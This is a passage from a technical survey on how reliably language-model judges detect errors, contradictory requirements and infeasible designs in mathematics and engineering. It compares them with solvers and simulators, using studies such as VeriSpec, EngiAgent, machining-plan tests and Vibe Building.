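The formal proofs with misleading comments began as real failures, so they also allow a rough comparison between natural errors and the other kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly in 52% of those pairs, compared with 46% for minimal changes and 50% for typical mistakes. These differences mean little with 50 pairs of each kind, and the added comments may have affected the result. The results do not suggest that natural errors are much harder to detect.

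*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges only on natural errors. Three leading models of the time wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong steps, was 86.5% for GPT-5, 57.6% for the Qwen process reward model that had reacted strongly to changed numbers, and 38.5% for a Skywork model. A judge that gave every step the same verdict would get 50%.

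The paper also reports the harmonic mean of the same two success rates, which is 42.4% for the Qwen model. Together, the two averages imply success rates of about 87% and 28%. Pandit and colleagues report that weak judges marked nearly every step as correct, so the lower rate must be for wrong steps. The model therefore marked roughly 72% of wrong steps as correct.

The problems were also much harder, so natural errors alone may not explain this poor result. A larger Qwen process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in the new benchmark. The errors in ProcessBench are natural too, so that drop must have another cause. The marking was also strict. A step counted as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, even if it was otherwise valid, and a model that checks each step separately will miss such errors.

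Planted errors probably make judges look somewhat better than they are, but nobody has measured by how much on problems of equal difficulty. Finding a planted error shows that a judge can find errors of that kind, while a judge that misses obvious planted errors is unlikely to do better with accidental ones.

### From word problems to physical designs

The method is easy to apply to physical designs. Suppose a client wants a bookshelf for an alcove 980 mm wide, and the design is 972 mm wide. An evaluator can keep the design and change the alcove's width in the brief to 900 mm, so the shelf no longer fits. A judge that checks the fit has to change its verdict. If its score barely changes, it did not check the design against the brief.

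However, a design can remain correct after a number in its brief changes. Almost any new distance makes the old answer to Jeff's problem incorrect, but the shelf still fits if the alcove becomes 1,000 mm wide, so a judge is right to keep its verdict. The evaluator therefore has to recheck whether the design is feasible for each altered brief, usually with a constraint check or a simulation.

Changed numbers are also easier to spot in a word problem than in a design. Jeff's solution contains the old distance, so a judge can find the mismatch by comparing 3 with 8, without solving anything. The drawing of a bracket may not show the load it was designed for. If the brief doubles the load, there are no mismatched numbers to find, and a judge can only tell whether the bracket is still strong enough by calculating the stress. The large drop that Qwen's model showed for changed numbers may therefore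 be a poor guide to how it would judge the bracket.

In mathematics, a faulty derivation makes a solution unreliable even if the answer is right. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for judges in mathematics and engineering, includes a set of solutions like this. But a physical bracket can be strong enough even if the designer's calculation was wrong, and a correct calculation does not help if the drawing shows a thinner part. An evaluator of designs therefore has to decide whether the judge is grading the reasoning or the object.

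Designs are also harder than derivations for a process reward model to score. The model can learn to give a low score to the first wrong step in a faulty derivation. The specification for the 900 mm bookshelf has no first wrong step, because the designer could fix the clash by changing the outside width, the bays or the panels.

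## Contradictory requirements in long specifications

The bookshelf's conflicting dimensions were a few lines apart. In a long engineering specification, two requirements that cannot both be met may be in different chapters, and each may be sensible by itself.

### Why distant contradictions are hard to find

A document with n clauses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of clauses, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. With 400 clauses there are 79,800 pairs, and in nearly all of them the two clauses are about unrelated things. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research in which human readers also struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the contradictory passages were far apart.

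Even a reviewer who checked every pair could miss a conflict. Suppose the specification for a camera drone has these requirements:

- Mass: the drone must carry a 1 kg camera.
- Battery capacity: the battery must hold no more than 100 Wh.
- Endurance: the drone must hover for at least 30 minutes.

Suppose also that hovering takes 200 W for each kilogram of the drone's total mass. Any two of the requirements are then compatible:

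- Mass and battery capacity: a drone that weighs 2.5 kg with its camera uses 500 W, so 100 Wh lasts 12 minutes.
- Mass and endurance: a drone that weighs 4 kg with its camera uses 800 W, so it needs a 400 Wh battery to hover for 30 minutes.
- Battery capacity and endurance: a 0.9 kg drone without a camera uses 180 W, so 100 Wh lasts 33 minutes.

A drone can't meet all three requirements, which are to carry a 1 kg camera, fly for half an hour and run on a 100 Wh battery. Over half an hour, the battery supplies 200 W, which is enough to lift 1 kg. The camera alone weighs that much, so no power is left to lift the drone itself. To notice the conflict, a reviewer also has to know how much power a drone needs per kilogram, which the document doesn't state. Checking every group of three clauses in a 400-clause document would mean checking more than 10 million groups.

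*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that there are sets of claims, of any size, that contradict each other only when all the claims are taken together. The proof is equivalent to trying to put N instruments into N − 1 compartments when no two may share. With three instruments and two compartments, each pair of instruments has its own rule against sharing, and a designer can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

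An apparent conflict may also be harmless. *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vehicle system in which one requirement allows at most three alerts in ten minutes and another sets a five-second deadline for an alert after any malfunction. These requirements clash only in some situations, such as when four malfunctions occur in ten minutes. If a sentence elsewhere in the specification exempted malfunction alerts from the limit, the two would not conflict.

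### VeriSpec's search for conflicting rules

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) present VeriSpec, which uses a language model to find such conflicts. They tested it on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's AI models should behave. The Model Spec governs behavior rather than the design of a product, so a conflict in it can leave a model without an acceptable response. But like a long engineering specification, it has related rules and exceptions scattered across sections.

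VeriSpec first splits the Model Spec into 405 rules. Each rule has a condition, the behaviour required when that condition holds, and a level of authority. VeriSpec keeps the relevant examples, definitions and exceptions with each rule. In the Model Spec, higher levels take precedence, so VeriSpec looks for conflicts only between rules at the same level.

VeriSpec then builds a graph of the rules. A language model sorts the rules into 45 topics, such as output format. VeriSpec links two rules of the same level if they share a topic, a subsection or a worked example, or if one refers to the other. It groups the rules by level and topic, then merges small groups with closely linked ones, which leaves 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. A group of 16 rules has only 120 pairs, compared with over 80,000 in the full set. Rules from distant sections can be in the same group.

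Claude Opus 5 examines each group five times. It may report a conflict only if it provides:

- a witness, which is a concrete situation in which both rules apply
- an argument that no response could satisfy both rules in that situation
- an argument that the surrounding examples and exceptions do not resolve the conflict.

One contradiction arises when a user asks for explanatory comments in a piece of code, wants only code back, and hasn't noticed a syntax error in it. One rule forbids changes that the user did not request, and another requires code to run. Fixing the error breaks the first rule, and leaving it breaks the second. The document gives neither rule priority, and the response can't include a separate note about the error because the user wants only code.

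VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed 5 of them. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the conflicts internally. Xie and colleagues also tried five simpler methods with the same model and the same number of attempts.

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed | Total cost | Cost per confirmed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent given the whole text | 9 | 0 | $27.66 | – |
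| Single prompt with the whole text | 16 | 0 | $4.92 | – |
| Section by section, original text | 10 | 1 | $58.64 | $58.64 |
| Section by section, extracted rules | 8 | 1 | $63.94 | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, no arguments required | 221 | 3 | $47.46 | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $55.62 | $11.12 |

The section-by-section methods found only a conflict between two rules in the same section. When given the whole text, the model often reported a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. Most of the 221 reports in the fifth row were wrong for similar reasons, and the three required arguments eliminated nearly all of these false alarms. The costs leave out the reviewers' time, so they understate VeriSpec's advantage. Without the arguments, people had to read about 74 reports for each real conflict, compared with fewer than 3 for VeriSpec.

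Still, the difference between five confirmed conflicts and three is small, and nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains. VeriSpec also defines a conflict as a clash between two rules, so it is not designed to find one like the drone's, where every pair of rules is compatible.

### Reading the whole document or dividing it

Language models can find distant contradictions, despite the zeros in the table. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions in four long documents: an investment prospectus, a licence agreement and two technical specifications. Each contradiction was between two distant sections. In the licence agreement, for example, one section caps compensation at 200% and another removes the cap for data breaches. Given the whole document, nine of the ten models tested missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions.

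Fukui then divided each document among five copies of the same model and combined their reviews into one report. With this setup, the same nine models missed between 74% and 100% of the contradictions. The instructions that assigned sections to the copies did not match the documents' structure, which could have caused part of the drop. But when Fukui corrected the instructions and repeated the test on two documents with Claude Opus 4.7, the share of contradictions found still fell from 87.5% to 15.0%.

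The two studies probably differ because they involved different kinds of conflict. Fukui wrote direct contradictions, whereas those in the Model Spec occurred naturally and appeared only in particular situations. The Model Spec also contains many exceptions that can make compatible rules look contradictory. Both studies suggest that dividing a document by section is a bad idea, because it separates clauses a reviewer needs to compare. VeriSpec also divides the document, but by subject.

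### Tests on engineering requirements and design documents

In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three members of the research team had agreed on which requirements were ambiguous, incomplete, incorrect, unnecessary or otherwise faulty. Each model reviewed the set 100 times.

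In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the problems and raised false alarms on 11% of the points where the experts saw none. GPT-5 found 47% and raised false alarms on 24%. (The paper's abstract attributes 47% and 11% to a single Anthropic model, but no model in the detailed results has both figures.) Claude's typical accuracy was 74%, which a model could match by never reporting a problem, because the experts had found problems at only 26% of the points. Newer models were not always better, and GPT-5.5 found only 30%.

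Claude typically missed half of the ambiguous requirements, 89% of the incorrect ones and all of the unnecessary ones. A reader can often spot ambiguous wording in the sentence itself, but has to compare a requirement with the project description to see that it is incorrect or unnecessary. These results fit the distinction between local polish and global consistency. However, there were only about 30 problems, so some categories contained very few. The benchmark also covers each requirement separately, so it does not test for conflicts between them.

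In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could find inconsistencies in software design documents at the Japanese company Fujitsu. They planted two mismatches in each pair of related documents, such as a process called "execute" in one and "execution" in the other. GPT-4o found 96% of the mismatches in documents of up to 500 Japanese characters and 89% at 4,000 to 5,000 characters, but only 33% at 6,000 to 7,000. In Fujitsu's trials with the car industry, nearly 70% of the design documents were longer than 5,000 characters.

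Some misses occurred because the model lost information when it converted spreadsheet tables into text. In other cases, the text was complete and the model still overlooked the mismatch. GPT-4o is an old model, and Fukui's results suggest that newer ones handle long documents better. But a mismatched name is an easy contradiction to find, since it requires no calculation or knowledge of how the product works.

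Neither study tests whether anyone could build the product. Shefa and colleagues left out feasibility because the project description gave too little information to judge it, and Fukuda and colleagues classed it as a matter for experts.

### What a solver can prove

A solver can check all the requirements together if somebody first writes them as formulas. Let m be the drone's total mass in kilograms, C its battery capacity in watt-hours and t its hovering time in hours. The requirements and the rule about power become:

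- m > 1
- C ≤ 100
- t ≥ 0.5
- C ≥ 200 × m × t

The total mass must exceed 1 kg because it includes both the drone and the camera. A solver such as Z3, a widely used program for logic and arithmetic, then looks for values that make every formula true. If such values exist, the set of formulas is satisfiable, and the solver can give an example. If the solver proves none exist, the set is unsatisfiable. Here the mass and endurance formulas make 200 × m × t greater than 100, so the battery would have to hold more than its limit. The proof covers every design the formulas describe. The same approach works for dimensions.

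The solver can also help find the requirements responsible for a conflict. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes deletion filtering, which removes one requirement at a time. If the rest still cannot all be met, the requirement stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. A requirement that the drone be orange would drop out, while the camera, battery and endurance requirements would remain. These form a minimal unsatisfiable subset, meaning that removing any one of them would end the conflict. The method works equally well whether a conflict involves two requirements or ten.

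Engineers used solvers this way before language models could help. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) describes a search for the smallest inconsistent subsets of aircraft requirements. In newer systems, a language model writes the formulas. According to *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025), one such system, SAT-LLM, found about 80% of the conflicts in a test, raised no false alarms, and did better than ChatGPT alone.

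However, the proof applies only to the formulas. Without the rule about power, the drone's requirements would be satisfiable, because no formula would connect the battery with the mass or the hovering time. Conditional requirements can also hide a conflict. "If a fault occurs, sound the alarm" and "if a fault occurs, keep the alarm silent" are satisfiable together, because both are true as long as no fault occurs. To find the conflict, the engineer has to add the assumption that a fault occurs, which serves the same purpose as VeriSpec's witness.

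Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, give a real example of a condition that can never occur. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic, and Z3 found the set consistent. But one requirement calls for an alarm if the pressure in the patient's venous line falls below a lower limit, and another states that the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Taken literally, the second requirement means the alarm will never sound. Z3 could show only that the alarm requirement was redundant, and an engineer would have to decide whether one of the two was wrong.

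Consistent requirements can also be dangerous. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each requirement and put these into the set one at a time. All 64 altered sets were still satisfiable, including one that reversed a requirement to disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C. They detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each altered formula with the original, which a reviewer who had only the faulty specification could not do.

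### Mistakes in the translation

If the translator writes C ≥ 100 instead of C ≤ 100, the drone's requirements become satisfiable. The solver can't detect the error because its input doesn't include the original sentence.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that leave the solver's verdict unchanged, such as a reversed comparison in a set that is satisfiable either way. The verdict cannot separate right from wrong translations in these cases, so its AUC is 0.5, or chance level. Another test, which translates the formula into words and back into logic and then compares the two formulas, had an AUC of only 0.578. A wrong formula can pass this test because the words may describe it accurately. All 64 dialysis formulas passed a test of this kind, but that is weak evidence that they match the original requirements.

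Singh and colleagues trained a language model to recognise faithful translations, and it did much better, with an AUC of 0.961. This model is itself a model-based judge, but its training labels came from a solver that compared each translation with a reference formula.

In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro list the requirements in descriptions of three systems in which robots carry out tasks such as delivering coffee. The model missed 28 of the 71 requirements that the researchers had identified. It often left out strict limits, and in one system it ignored the robot's battery charge altogether. It also invented plausible requirements, such as a safe following distance.

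In a separate test, the model received the correct requirements and only had to translate them into formulas. Of the 72 formulas, 95.8% had valid syntax but only 77.8% had the right meaning. More than half of those counted as right were accepted by an LLM judge rather than by an exact match with the reference, so the 77.8% is uncertain.

Sometimes the original sentence is ambiguous. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each dialysis requirement five times and used the solver to check whether the versions were equivalent. The versions differed in meaning for 12 of the 64 requirements. For instance, two requirements set limits for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL/min, and the translations differed on which limit applied at exactly 200. This check can flag unclear sentences, but it would miss any that the model misreads the same way all five times.

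Xie and colleagues chose not to translate the Model Spec into logic because it relies on distinctions, such as those between "may", "should" and "must", that formal languages tend to lose. Requirements about mass, capacity and time lose much less in translation. An engineer can compare the drone's four formulas with the original sentences in a minute or two, and the solver can then check every combination.

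## Engineering answers scored as text and checked for feasibility

A design can break a requirement even when the requirements are consistent with each other. To test whether a quality score reflects such a failure, researchers need to judge the same answer twice, once for the quality of its modelling and reasoning and once for whether the design would work. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports both judgments for answers to 53 open-ended engineering problems.

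### The check for feasibility

The problems come from peer-reviewed papers. Twenty-one are about markets with several participants, twelve about scheduling, ten about planning and design, and ten about the control of autonomous systems such as drones. An answer is feasible only if it keeps to the data in the problem and satisfies every mandatory constraint. Programs test the numbers and constraints, and human experts confirm the yes-or-no result.

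One problem asks for the cheapest set of solar panels that will produce 50,000 kWh a year on 420 m² of usable roof. The answer has 102 panels of 0.330 kW and 3 panels of 0.275 kW, all facing south at a tilt of 30°. At that angle, each kilowatt of panels produces 1,450 kWh a year. Three short calculations are enough to check it:

- capacity = 102 × 0.330 + 3 × 0.275 = 34.485 kW
- energy = 34.485 × 1,450 = 50,003 kWh a year
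- area = 102 × 1.94 + 3 × 1.64 = 202.8 m²

The panels produce enough electricity and fit on the roof, so the design is feasible. The answer gives their share of the usable roof as 49.6% instead of 48.3%, but this mistake breaks no constraint. The check relies on the problem's own figures, so it would not detect shade from a neighbouring building.

Two experts identified the mandatory constraints for each of the 53 problems, and a third settled their disagreements, which affected 4 problems. In one of these, two power stations, a wind farm and a storage unit have to meet electricity demand over eight hours. One expert thought the storage unit also had to finish with a minimum charge, but the group decided that this was a preference because the problem did not ask for it. The paper does not report how often experts disagreed about the answers themselves, of which there should be 954 (six methods,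 three language models and 53 problems).

Zhou, Zou and colleagues name four common errors, which the storage unit in that problem can illustrate. The unit starts with 100 MWh, holds at most 200 MWh, and is 85% efficient.

- Fancy but vague modelling: the answer proposes an advanced method, such as a multi-level game between power companies, but gives no equations that a program could solve.
- Altering key data: the answer gives the unit a capacity of 300 MWh.
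- Violating physical laws: the unit delivers 100 MWh in the first hour without charging. If the 85% applies to discharging, this takes 118 MWh, and the unit has only 100.
- Over-constraining the model: the answer adds an unnecessary rule, such as a ban on the unit ever dropping below its starting charge, and no schedule can then meet the demand.

A judge can detect the first error by looking for equations. It has to compare the answer with the problem to detect altered data. The physical error is the hardest to see, because 100 MWh equals the unit's capacity and is well within its power limit. The judge has to combine the starting charge, the delivery and the efficiency, much as it had to add up the bays and panels of the bookshelf.

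### Who gave the quality scores

Each answer also has four scores from 0 to 10, for extracting the relevant information, reasoning with specialist knowledge, balancing competing goals and handling uncertainty. *EngiAgent* does not state who or what gave these scores. Zhou, Zou and colleagues call them "text-based quality metrics" in slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, a term that could apply to scores from either a person or a model.

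A model-based judge probably gave at least the first version of the scores in *EngiAgent*. This is an inference, and the best evidence for it is *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from many of the same researchers that introduced the four criteria. *EngiBench* had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score each open-ended answer against a rubric and averaged the two scores, and human annotators then reviewed and adjusted the result.

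In *EngiBench*, DeepSeek-V3's answers averaged 6.40 when only people scored them and 6.36 when only models did. For GPT-4.1's answers, the averages were 7.21 and 7.05. These close averages suggest that a person using the same rubric would be about as generous as an AI judge, though they don't prove that people and models agreed on individual answers.

The rubric and the prompt probably matter more. The scoring prompt in *EngiBench* contains the answer and the criteria but leaves out the problem, so a judge could notice altered data only if the criteria repeated the original figure. One of the highest-scoring answers, with an average of 9.475, is a plan for allocating pens on a sheep farm. The published reasons for its marks quote passages from the plan. For example, the plan gets 4 out of 4 for modelling random events because it states a probability distribution for each and describes a simulation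 of 1,000 scenarios. None of the reasons mentions running that simulation or checking that the sheep fit into the pens.

The same two models gave the right verdict on more than 98% of 300 simpler problems, but there they had a reference answer.

### High scores for infeasible answers

Zhou, Zou and colleagues tested several agent systems, which take a language model through a problem in stages. MM-Agent came from research on mathematical modelling, DS-Agent came from data science, and EngiAgent is the researchers' own system. All had access to the same solver. The table gives the average of the four quality scores, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

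| Language model | System | Gave a numerical solution | Feasible | Average score, all answers | Average score, feasible answers | Implied average, infeasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | MM-Agent | 11.32% | 5.66% | 8.12 | 8.34 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DS-Agent | 77.36% | 28.30% | 6.76 | 7.59 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | EngiAgent | 79.25% | 75.47% | 7.24 | 7.50 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MM-Agent | 9.43% | 3.77% | 6.12 | 7.56 | 6.1 |
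| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DS-Agent | 60.38% | 0.00% | 6.62 | – | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EngiAgent | 52.83% | 50.94% | 6.89 | 7.34 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | MM-Agent | 13.21% | 7.55% | 7.14 | 8.00 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | DS-Agent | 62.26% | 5.66% | 5.10 | 5.85 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | EngiAgent | 66.04% | 64.15% | 7.72 | 8.12 | 7.0 |

With DeepSeek-V3, MM-Agent had the best average score but gave only 3 feasible answers out of 53, while EngiAgent scored almost a point lower and gave 40. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, DS-Agent had the second-highest score but no feasible answers. It scored higher than a simpler version of EngiAgent that works through its stages in a fixed order (6.32), although 39.62% of that version's answers were feasible. Score and feasibility do not always conflict, since EngiAgent came first on both with GPT-4o.

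The implied averages assume that the overall score is an average over all 53 problems. If p is the feasible share, T the average score of all answers and F the average score of the feasible ones, then

average of the infeasible answers = (T − pF) / (1 − p)

For EngiAgent with DeepSeek-V3, this gives (7.24 − 0.7547 × 7.50) / 0.2453 = 6.4. MM-Agent's figure of 8.1 hardly depends on how its feasible answers scored, because it had only three. If all three had received a perfect 10, the other 50 would still have averaged 8.0.

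The scores do carry some information about feasibility. Feasible answers scored higher than infeasible ones in 13 of the 14 combinations of method and language model for which the same calculation is possible. The exception is GPT-4o without any agent system, which gave only three feasible answers. The difference may partly arise because easy problems lead to answers that are both feasible and well argued. No single criterion explains the difference. For EngiAgent, it was largest in specialist reasoning with DeepSeek-V3 and in handling uncertainty with the other two models.

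But a high score doesn't guarantee that a design is feasible. With DeepSeek-V3, MM-Agent's infeasible answers averaged 8.1 and EngiAgent's feasible answers averaged 7.5. Any pass mark low enough to accept most of EngiAgent's feasible answers would probably also accept many of MM-Agent's infeasible ones.

The two high-scoring systems failed in different ways. MM-Agent with DeepSeek-V3 gave numerical solutions to only six of the 53 problems, and three of those were feasible. It often stopped at describing a model, so most of its infeasible answers contained no finished design that could break a physical law. A judge could notice the missing solutions without engineering knowledge if the rubric asked for them. DS-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash is better evidence that faulty designs can score well. Its average score was 6.62, even though all 32 of its numerical solutions conflicted with the data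 or broke a constraint.

The published results contain at least one error. For DeepSeek-V3 without an agent system, they list 0.00% of answers as feasible but give an average score of 6.44 for its feasible answers. The three language models are also old, and newer ones would probably produce more feasible answers.

### A lenient judge backed by a solver

EngiAgent itself contains an LLM judge, called the Verifier. One part of the system turns the problem into optimisation code, and the Verifier compares the code with the problem. A solver then runs the code.

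The Verifier's prompt is very lenient. It tells the model to pass the code unless it finds a catastrophic error, such as maximising a cost that should be minimised or leaving out the conservation of energy. After more than five rejections in a row, the prompt tells the model to be more tolerant, and after more than eight, more tolerant still. The paper's main text says that the Verifier does not allow mandatory constraints to be deleted arbitrarily, but the prompt describes removing strict constraints as a reasonable compromise if earlier code had no solution.

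With GPT-4o, EngiAgent gave numerical solutions to 35 problems, and 34 were feasible. Feasibility fell sharply when the researchers removed the Verifier. A lenient judge can be useful here because the solver enforces the formulas in the code, so the judge mainly has to catch missing or wrong ones. However, the judge may let the system drop a mandatory constraint to get a solution, and the solver cannot detect this.

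### Judges that rank antennas much as people do

Other evidence is more favourable to model-based judges. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design*, compared how people and language models ranked antenna designs. These antennas should radiate efficiently in one frequency band and as little as possible in the bands around it, and these goals conflict. The researchers wrote 30 sets of requirements, and people ranked the same 15 designs against each set. Each judge received the requirements, a table of the designs' performance and one example of an expert's ranking.

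The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of designs and d is the difference between a design's two ranks. The average correlation with the human rankings was 0.83 for GPT-5, 0.82 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.80 for GPT-5 mini. Shuffling the designs in the table barely changed the result, so the judges were not simply favouring designs near the top.

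This is good evidence that a language model can weigh several conflicting requirements much as a person would. But the performance figures in the table came from an electromagnetic simulator, so the judges did not have to work out how an antenna would behave. Without a simulator's output, a judge can do far worse. In *Vibe Building* (2026), 58.43% of the building designs that such a judge accepted were false acceptances. Li and colleagues also took their requirements from the results of earlier simulations, so each set was physically achievable and the judges did not have to recognise an impossible request.

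A correlation of 0.8 also leaves room for a serious mistake. Suppose a judge copies the human ranking of 15 designs exactly, except that it moves the design in eleventh place to the top. That design moves ten places and ten others move one place each, so the sum of d² is 110 and

ρ = 1 − 6 × 110 / (15 × 224) = 0.80

If the eleventh design breaks a mandatory limit, the judge has recommended an infeasible antenna.

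The same measure can be applied to *EngiAgent* by ranking its six methods once by average score and once by feasible share. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for DeepSeek-V3, though six methods are too few for precise figures. Agreement between the rankings also doesn't show that a method's answers are feasible. With GPT-4o, MM-Agent came third in both rankings, but 49 of its 53 answers were infeasible.

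### Machining plans

A machinist makes a metal part by cutting material away from a larger piece, called the stock. The order of the steps matters, and one wrong step can ruin the part even if the others are good.

*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) describes the results of asking language models how to make a small brass part. Karvonen, who has machined prototype parts for rocket engines, considered this one routine. Most models overlooked obvious features in the picture of the part. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about one attempt in four, but its plans still contained physical errors.

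Gemini's usual plan was to clamp one end of the part in a holder, machine some features, then turn the holder by 90° and drill a hole through the part. But the hole belongs in the clamped end, where the holder blocks the drill. Each instruction is a normal machining step, and the error appears only when the reader pictures where the holder is. Gemini also overlooked the risk that such a long, thin part would bend or vibrate under the tool. When Karvonen raised the problem, Gemini suggested supporting the far end, which is standard advice but can make thin brass bow. The plans were full of textbook details such as cutting speeds, so a judge that rewarded specific technical content might well have scored them highly.

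Karvonen's account is one expert's reading of plans for one part, without numerical scores, and the models it covers are now old. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, from 2026, describes a more systematic test. In it, Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded the firm Amodo, gave newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe, which spins the stock against a cutting tool. The models wrote their plans in a fixed format, and a program applied 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks to each plan, such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts and whether the final diameter was within tolerance. The score was the percentage of checks passed.

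A score below 100% usually meant a failed part. For example, if the plan leaves out resetting the machine's position readout after the first cut, all later dimensions will be wrong. Even so, a plan that fails one check out of 40 scores 97.5%, which looks excellent, just as the bookshelf that did not fit could score 0.8. A model with a 98% chance of passing each of 40 independent checks would produce a perfect plan only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). In practice, one mistake often causes several failed checks, so perfect plans would be somewhat more common.

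The checks were occasionally too strict with plans that scored above 95% and had only harmless faults, such as a type of clamp that takes longer to set up. A lenient quality score carries the opposite risk. The expert who wanted the storage unit to finish with a minimum charge was similarly strict.

The models did well on one test of global consistency. Andy offered them a bar that was long enough to contain the part but left only 5 mm for holding it and cutting it off. Every model rejected this bar every time. To do so, a model had to compare the bar's length with the total length needed for the part and the later steps, which is very similar to checking whether the bookshelf fits.

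The models were less reliable on other steps that depend on what comes later. The tool has to cut at least 2 mm beyond the end of the part, to leave room to cut the part off cleanly. Most models got this wrong more often than not, though Gemini usually got it right. Models also confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one on the second drawing, and sometimes forgot to support the end of the bar. No model produced a plan that would have made the second part. Many attempts, particularly Claude's, did not produce a plan the program could score.

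Andy then had the models review their own plans before submitting them. Some received no guidance, some a sentence telling them to consider the order of steps, the tools, the dimensions and the cutting directions, and some 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. None of the three approaches improved the scores.

Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because the models sometimes left out steps that they had used correctly elsewhere. Each model reviewed its plan with all its earlier work in the prompt, which may have led it to repeat the same assumptions. Andy did not test whether a separate judge, given only the drawing and the finished plan, would have found more errors.

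## Building structures accepted by a language model instead of a physics engine

In Andy's test, the models reviewed their own machining plans, but a program determined whether the plans would work. *Vibe Building* directly compares a program with a language model as the judge. Its researchers built a system in which a structural program decides when a building design is finished, then had a language model make that decision instead and changed nothing else.

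### How a design passes

The system, PE-Loop (short for "physics engine in the loop"), designs the concrete frame of a building from a written brief, a sketch or photographs. A language model reads the brief and chooses a starting arrangement, such as whether the building needs a core, which is a stiff concrete shaft usually built around the lifts and stairs. The physics engine, a structural program, then calculates how the frame responds to its own weight, to wind and to an earthquake. It takes the worst result for each quantity and compares it with the limit in the local building code:

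margin = s × (limit − demand) / |limit|

The demand is the calculated value, and s is +1 for a maximum limit and −1 for a minimum limit. A design passes only if every margin is at least zero.

The table shows three typical constraints with invented values. Storey drift is how far one floor moves sideways relative to the floor below, as a share of the storey's height. The torsional ratio is the largest movement on a floor divided by the average, so it rises when the building twists. Base shear is the horizontal earthquake force at the base of the building, as a share of its weight. The code sets a minimum so that engineers do not design for too weak an earthquake.

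| Constraint | Limit | Demand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storey drift | at most 0.125% | 0.130% | (0.125 − 0.130) / 0.125 = −0.04 |
| Torsional ratio | at most 1.40 | 1.26 | (1.40 − 1.26) / 1.40 = +0.10 |
| Base shear | at least 1.60% | 1.92% | −(1.60 − 1.92) / 1.60 = +0.20 |

The average margin is about +0.09, but the design fails because it drifts too far. In a storey 3 m high, the floor moves 3.9 mm and the code limit is 3.75 mm, a difference too small to see in a drawing.

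PE-Loop chooses square columns from 45 sizes between 0.30 m and 2.50 m. It tests the largest size first. If that passes, it repeatedly halves the range to find the smallest size that passes, which takes at most eight evaluations in all. If the largest size fails, the language model receives a list of the violated constraints and picks one change, such as another core, another wall or different beams. The search then starts again. After three changes or 15 evaluations without success, PE-Loop reports that it found no acceptable design.

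The researchers also built VB-Bench, a collection of 3,577 buildings under six families of building codes. They screened 3,216 of these with an exhaustive search that used no language model. Resizing the columns and beams was enough for 1,836 buildings, 345 also needed extra cores or walls, and the search found no solution for the other 1,035. The main comparison uses 130 of the 345, because nearly every system can solve the buildings that only need resizing and none can solve those for which the search found no solution.

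### The same loop with a language model as judge

To compare judges, the researchers ran 60 of the 130 buildings three times each, giving 180 attempts per judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed all the changes. One judge was the same model, and another was the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The structural program checked every submitted design afterwards. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

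| Who accepts | Designs accepted | Noncompliant among the accepted | Compliant designs delivered | Evaluations wasted on misdirected repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural program | 140 of 180 (77.78%) | 0 of 140 | 140 (77.78%) | 0% |
| Same language model | 89 of 180 (49.44%) | 52 of 89 (58.43%) | 37 (20.56%) | 44.41% |
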